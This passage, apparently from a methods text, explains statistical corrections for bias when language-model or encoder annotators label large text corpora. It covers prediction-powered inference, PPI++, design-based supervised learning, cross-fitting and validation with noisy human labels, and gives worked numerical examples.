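Here q is the share of texts the model labels positive, r is its recall and s is its specificity. For this annotator, p = (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%.

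The researcher has to estimate r and s, and for a rare category the result depends heavily on s. If the correction sample showed a specificity of 94%, the formula would give 3.9%, and at 96% it would give 6.1%. Errors of that size are common, because a random sample of 1,000 texts contains about 950 negatives, enough to estimate specificity only to within about 1.4 points. A benchmark with 500 positives and 500 negatives has about half as many negatives, which raises the standard error of the corrected prevalence from 0.83 to 1.1 points.

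The formula also assumes that the error rates hold for the corpus being studied. Rates taken from a published benchmark may not. If specificity was 98% on the benchmark but is 95% here, the "corrected" prevalence is 8.2%.

### Adding the gap between people and the model

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid estimating the error rates separately. Their method takes the model's average over the corpus and adds the average gap between the human label and the model's label in the correction sample:

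p̂ = (1/N) Σ_i Ŷ_i + (1/m) Σ_j (Y_j − Ŷ_j)

N is the number of texts in the corpus, m is the number in the correction sample, Ŷ is the model's label and Y is the human label. Suppose people label 54 of the 1,000 sampled texts positive and the model labels 95 positive. The average of Y − Ŷ is then −4.1 percentage points, so the correction lowers the estimate from 9.25% to 5.15%.

If the model flags too large a share of the corpus, it flags too large a share of a random sample of that corpus by the same amount, on average. This is true however the model works and whatever mistakes it makes. The same method gives valid confidence intervals for medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients.

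Validity does not guarantee precision, however. When the corpus is much larger than the sample, the standard error is approximately

SE = √[(e − b²) / m]

where e is the share of texts on which the model and the people disagree and b is the model's bias, q − p. Here e is 5.25% and b is 4.25 points, which gives a standard error of 0.71 points. Ignoring the model and using only the 1,000 human labels gives √[p(1 − p)/m], or 0.69 points. The million model labels have made the estimate slightly worse.

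As a rough rule, the plain correction helps only if the model is wrong less often than the category occurs. This annotator is wrong on 5.25% of texts and only 5% belong to the category, so by this rule the correction does not help. For a category that covers 2% of texts, the human labels alone would give a far more precise estimate than the plain correction would with a 95% accurate annotator.

### Weighting the model's contribution

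*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

p̂ = (1/m) Σ_j Y_j + λ [ (1/N) Σ_i Ŷ_i − (1/m) Σ_j Ŷ_j ]

The formula gives the human estimate when λ is 0 and the plain correction when λ is 1. The term in brackets compares the share of texts the model labels positive in the corpus with the share in the sample. If the share is higher in the sample, the sample probably contains too many positives, so the formula lowers the human estimate a little.

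For a yes-or-no label and a very large corpus, the best weight is the model's precision minus the share of positives among the texts it did not flag. Here that is 0.486 − 0.006 = 0.48, the same factor by which labelling errors shrank the remote-work pay premium in the last section. People label 5.4% of the sample positive, while the model labels 9.5% of the sample and 9.25% of the corpus positive. The estimate is therefore 5.4 + 0.48 × (9.25 − 9.5) = 5.28%, and its standard error falls to 0.53 percentage points.

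The table compares the methods for this annotator and for a better one that labels 99% of negatives correctly. It also gives the number of random human labels needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus one point.

| Method | 95% specificity: standard error | Labels needed | 99% specificity: standard error | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.69 | 1,800 | 0.69 | 1,800 |
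| Rogan–Gladen | 0.83 | 2,600 | 0.42 | 670 |
| Plain correction | 0.71 | 1,900 | 0.38 | 560 |
| Weighted correction | 0.53 | 1,100 | 0.36 | 490 |

Without correction, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.03 points, but a bias of 4.25 points with the weaker annotator or 0.45 with the better one. A more accurate annotator makes the corrected estimate more precise, but the random human sample makes it valid. It would be valid even if the model's labels were worthless, because λ would then be close to zero and the estimate would rely on the human labels.

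*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for judging chatbot answers, which involves the same statistics. It proves that in large samples the plain correction always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes-or-no labels no method using only these two sets of labels can be more precise than the weighted correction. To get more precision from the same number of human labels, a researcher has to choose the texts differently or use more information about them.

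### Choosing which texts people read

Suppose the researchers draw 500 texts from the 92,500 the model flagged and 500 from the 907,500 it did not. They calculate the share of positives in each group and weight the two shares by group size. The standard error falls from 0.53 to 0.36 points, the same drop that raising specificity from 95% to 99% would give. Reading more flagged texts helps because the model is wrong about half the time on those, but right on nearly all the unflagged ones.

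The improvement depends on very few texts, though. The 500 unflagged texts should contain about three positives, and each one adds 0.18 percentage points to the estimate. If the coders found none, the estimate would be 4.5%, and if they found six, it would be 5.6%.

Duan and Pelger (2026) developed this idea into a method called AI-Powered Inference in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*. The method concentrates human labels on the texts where the model's labels are least reliable, and it combines several models and prompts, weighting them to make the final estimate as precise as possible. In a study of how news sentiment relates to stock returns, the confidence interval was about half as long as the one from human labels alone, which would need roughly four times as many labels to match it.

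In any sampling design, every text needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. Sending human coders only the 1,000 texts on which the model is least confident breaks this rule, because the model's confident mistakes can't appear in the sample. The correction stays valid if uncertain texts have a higher chance of selection and all others have a lower but still nonzero one.

The sample also has to cover the whole period and every group the study compares. If a monthly series runs from January 2019 to June 2026, 1,000 human labels are only about 11 a month, too few to correct each month separately. The researchers would have to pool months and assume that the model's errors stayed the same within each pool, which was not true of the remote-work dictionary.

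### Correcting a regression

For linear regressions in which the label is the outcome, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, describe a correction that takes two regressions and a subtraction. The researcher regresses the model's label on the explanatory variables in the corpus. In the correction sample, the researcher regresses the model's error (its label minus the human one) on the same variables. The corrected coefficient is

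β_corrected = β_model − β_error

In the last section's example, the model produced a false gap of 2.85 points between two groups because its specificity was 95% in one and 98% in the other. With 1,000 human labels in each group, the researcher would find, on average, that the model overstates prevalence by 4.25 points in the first group and 1.4 in the second. Subtracting each group's error from its estimate would, on average, bring the gap back to zero.

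The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.86 points, so its 95% interval extends about 1.7 points either side of zero. A real difference of one point would usually go undetected. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 6,000 human labels per group with the plain correction.

Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, also handles logistic regression and unequal sampling. It starts by training a small second model to predict the human label from the annotator's label and other facts about the text, such as the author's party. If ĝ_i is that prediction, π_i the chance that people read text i, and R_i is 1 if they did read it and 0 otherwise, the method replaces each label with

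Ỹ_i = ĝ_i + (R_i / π_i)(Y_i − ĝ_i)

and runs the regression on Ỹ.

Suppose people read one text in 100, and ĝ is 0.3 for a group of texts of which half are really positive. An unread text counts as 0.3, a text that people labelled positive counts as 0.3 + 100 × 0.7 = 70.3, and one they labelled negative counts as 0.3 − 100 × 0.3 = −29.7. These values make no sense for a single text, but the texts that people read average 20.3. With 99 unread texts at 0.3 for each of these, the group averages 0.5, which is correct. The correction therefore works even if ĝ is badly wrong, provided that the researcher knows π. If every text has the same π and the researcher uses the annotator's own label as ĝ, the average of Ỹ is the plain correction described above.

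### Keeping training texts out of the correction sample

Reusing a fine-tuned annotator's training texts as the correction sample can hide its errors. Suppose the researchers fine-tune an encoder on 1,000 human-labelled texts and then correct its estimate with the same texts. An encoder that has memorised those labels agrees with the human coders on all 1,000, so the estimated gap is zero and the "corrected" prevalence is still 9.25%. Partial memorising makes the correction too small. Prompted annotators mostly avoid this problem, but developing a prompt on the correction sample causes a milder version of it.

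The simplest solution is to use separate texts for training and correction, but this splits a limited supply of human labels. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, use all of them for both purposes through cross-fitting, which works like this:

1. Divide the human-labelled texts at random into, say, five parts.
2. Train the annotator on four parts and have it label the fifth, along with the rest of the corpus.
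3. Repeat until each part has been the one left out.
4. Average the five sets of corpus labels, and compute the gap by comparing each human label with the prediction of the annotator that did not train on it.

Zrnic and Candès found cross-prediction consistently more powerful than setting some labels aside for training. Its confidence intervals also varied less from one sample to another. It requires five training runs and five passes over the corpus, which is trivial for an encoder labeling a million texts but not for a generative model labeling a billion.

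Design-based supervised learning also uses cross-fitting, but only for the second model, ĝ. This does not prevent leakage when the annotator was trained on the same human labels, because the leak comes through the annotator's own labels. Another way to avoid the leak is distillation, in which a larger model labels the training texts, so all the human labels can be used for testing and correction.

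Hansen and colleagues trained the final version of their remote-work encoder on all 10,000 human-labelled fragments, so those fragments cannot be used to correct the published series. Correcting it would require new labels, preferably for adverts from every year up to 2026.

### How the corrections perform in tests

Egami and colleagues tested their method on congressional bills. They used GPT-3 to label whether each bill concerned the economy, then related that label to the sponsor's party, chamber and ideology in a regression. The corrected estimates had little bias, and their confidence intervals covered the true value about as often as they should. Typical errors were 14% smaller than with human labels alone, and 31% smaller when GPT-3's prompt included five examples.

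They also estimated category prevalence in 17 datasets, using 100 human labels per dataset and an older prompted model, Flan-UL2. These are three of the results.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Coverage of 95% interval, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Typical error, human labels alone | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 0.6% | 96% | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
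| Emotion | 70% | 67% | 94% | 3.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Power relations | 61% | 0% | 95% | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |

The correction brought coverage to or near 95% even on tasks where Flan-UL2's labels were poor, but on those tasks the corrected estimates were barely more precise than estimates from 100 human labels alone.

Ludwig and colleagues ran a similar simulation on congressional bills, with four GPT models and many prompts. Each simulated dataset had 5,000 bills, 250 with human labels. Uncorrected coefficients were often badly biased. After correction, confidence intervals had close to the right coverage with every model and prompt, and the average squared error was smaller than with the human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels. Correction also leaves less room for choosing a convenient model, because the corrected estimates all scatter around the right value,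 though an analyst who tried many annotators could still pick the most favorable one.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon et al., 2025) compared prediction-powered inference with design-based supervised learning on four datasets of short texts in English and German. The annotators were BERT and three larger models, and each task was a logistic regression with five coefficients. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the comparison started at 200. This is consistent with the good results that Egami and colleagues had with 100, since they estimated a prevalence, which is a single number, and a regression with five coefficients needs more data.

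Prediction-powered inference had smaller errors than the expert labels alone at every sample size. Design-based supervised learning was clearly better on average but less dependable. On a misinformation dataset, it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not find out why. They suggest its weights may sometimes make it unstable. A cautious team could run both methods and investigate any disagreement.

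The least encouraging results come from Baumann and colleagues, who tested 21 ways of using human labels to prevent the wrong conclusions described in the last section. The methods differed in how the researchers chose texts for people to label, in whether they used the human labels alone, mixed them with model labels or applied a correction, and in which model they used. All the models were prompted.

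Using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive in about 10% of cases where the full human-labelled data showed no effect. Adding uncorrected model labels raised this to between 30% and 38%. The researchers summarise this as 100 human labels outperforming 100,000 from models, although no dataset in their experiment had more than 10,000 texts. The corrections brought false positives down to roughly the level of human labels alone, and one of them, Confidence-Driven Inference, reached the intended 5% with 100 human labels. However, the share of real effects missed was up to 60 percentage points higher with the corrections than with the uncorrected mix of human and model labels.

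Part of this trade-off is unavoidable. Analyses of uncorrected labels detect more effects, real and false, because their confidence intervals are too narrow. An interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty from 100 human labels is wide, and most effects in social science are small, so the corrected analysis will often miss real ones.

Baumann and colleagues found that 1,000 human labels alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions overall, about 20%, and did better than the corrections on average. This seems to conflict with the simulations of Ludwig and colleagues. Dataset size probably explains much of the difference. The human sample could be up to 70% of a dataset, which leaves few additional texts for the model to label, so an analysis of the human labels alone is already close to the full one used as the reference. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues similarly found that design-based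 supervised learning fell behind the expert labels alone once nearly every text had an expert label. In a corpus of millions, the human sample is a tiny fraction of the texts, so the model's labels can add much more. The results of Baumann and colleagues are still a good reason to report the human-only estimate beside the corrected one, because if the corrected interval is not narrower, the model's labels have added nothing to that estimate.

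### Labels as explanatory variables, and correction without human labels

When the label is an explanatory variable, Battaglia and colleagues offer a simple correction that needs only the share of all texts that are false positives, f. With no other variables in the regression, it amounts to

γ_corrected = γ_model × [1 + f / (q(1 − q))]

The formula assumes that errors are rare and unrelated to the outcome. In the last section's example, remote jobs truly pay $10,000 more. With 99% specificity, the labels give a premium of about $8,200, and the formula raises it to $9,700. With 95% specificity, the labels give $4,800, and the formula raises it only to $7,500 because the errors are no longer rare.

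The method suits very large corpora. In a simulation with 25,000 texts and 1,000 human labels, the uncorrected 95% interval covered the true coefficient about 5% of the time, even though only 1.2% of the model's labels were wrong. The corrected interval covered it about 95% of the time and was much narrower than the interval from the human labels alone.

Battaglia and colleagues also describe a method that needs no human labels. It estimates the hidden variable and the regression together, in one statistical model of both the text and the outcome. They demonstrate it for topic models, which describe each text as a mixture of word lists and specify how the words arise from the mixture. The accuracy of the estimates depends on how accurate that description is. There is no comparable model of how a fine-tuned encoder's mistakes arise, so this method isn't available for most of the annotators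 discussed here.

*When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proposes a partial solution. The researcher makes two predictions for each text from independent splits of the data and uses one as an instrument for the other. This keeps only the part of one prediction that the other can predict, which removes errors specific to either one. If the coders misread a rule, though, two encoders trained on different halves of their work would share that error, and it would remain.

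Ludwig and colleagues make the same objection to using one prompt as an instrument for another, since different prompts and even different models tend to produce the same mistakes. They also reject the argument that a good enough model needs no checking, and are wary of defining the concept as whatever a given model outputs. If 60% of model-prompt combinations showed a positive relationship and 40% a negative one, that definition would leave the researcher with no answer. They advise collecting a small human sample whenever there is a trustworthy way to label the texts.

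### When the human labels are wrong

Every correction that uses a human sample moves the estimate towards the share that its coders would have found if they had labelled the whole corpus. Suppose that 5% of the corpus is truly positive, and that the coders find 90% of positive texts and correctly reject 98% of the others. They would label 6.4% of the corpus positive, so a correction based on their labels would converge on 6.4% as the sample grows. A model that also finds 90% of positive texts but correctly rejects 99% of the others would give an uncorrected estimate of 5.45%, which is closer to the truth.

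*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) argues that correcting with noisy human labels can bias an estimate when the labels are used as explanatory variables. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of their variation reflects the concept and the rest is noise, a true effect of 10 appears as 7, and the correction pulls the model-based estimate towards 7. The evidence includes simulations and 14,164 human annotations of 10,489 television adverts. Uncorrected model labels sometimes gave coefficients closer to a reliability-adjusted estimate than the human labels did, especially for features on which the raters disagreed most. These cases were not easy to identify from the usual validation scores.

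That last point weakens the case for skipping the correction. An uncorrected estimate may be closer to the truth, but the researcher cannot know when it is. If labels are noisy because coders make slips, the most direct remedy is to have two people label each text in the correction sample and an adjudicator settle their differences. This halves the number of texts a given budget covers and widens the interval by about 40%, which is worth accepting if the coders' bias is larger than the extra uncertainty.

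The remedy in *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* is to use a second independent rater as an instrument. For a numerical rating with random errors, the estimate is

β = Cov(outcome, rater 2) / Cov(rater 1, rater 2)

Noise in either rating does not affect the two covariances on average, as long as the raters' errors are unrelated to each other and to the outcome. The method needs more double-rated texts when the raters agree less. Yes-or-no labels need a further adjustment because their errors depend on the true label, which makes the simple ratio too high, by about 18% if rater 1 has 90% recall and 95% specificity.

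If two raters misread the codebook in the same way, their errors are not independent, and the instrument treats their shared mistake as truth. Ludwig and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining the target as the label that the researcher's preferred procedure would give if it could cover every text. Under that definition, a correction based on expert readers has the right target even when the experts make mistakes. The researcher then has to describe the result as the share of texts that these readers would put in the category, and say who the readers were.
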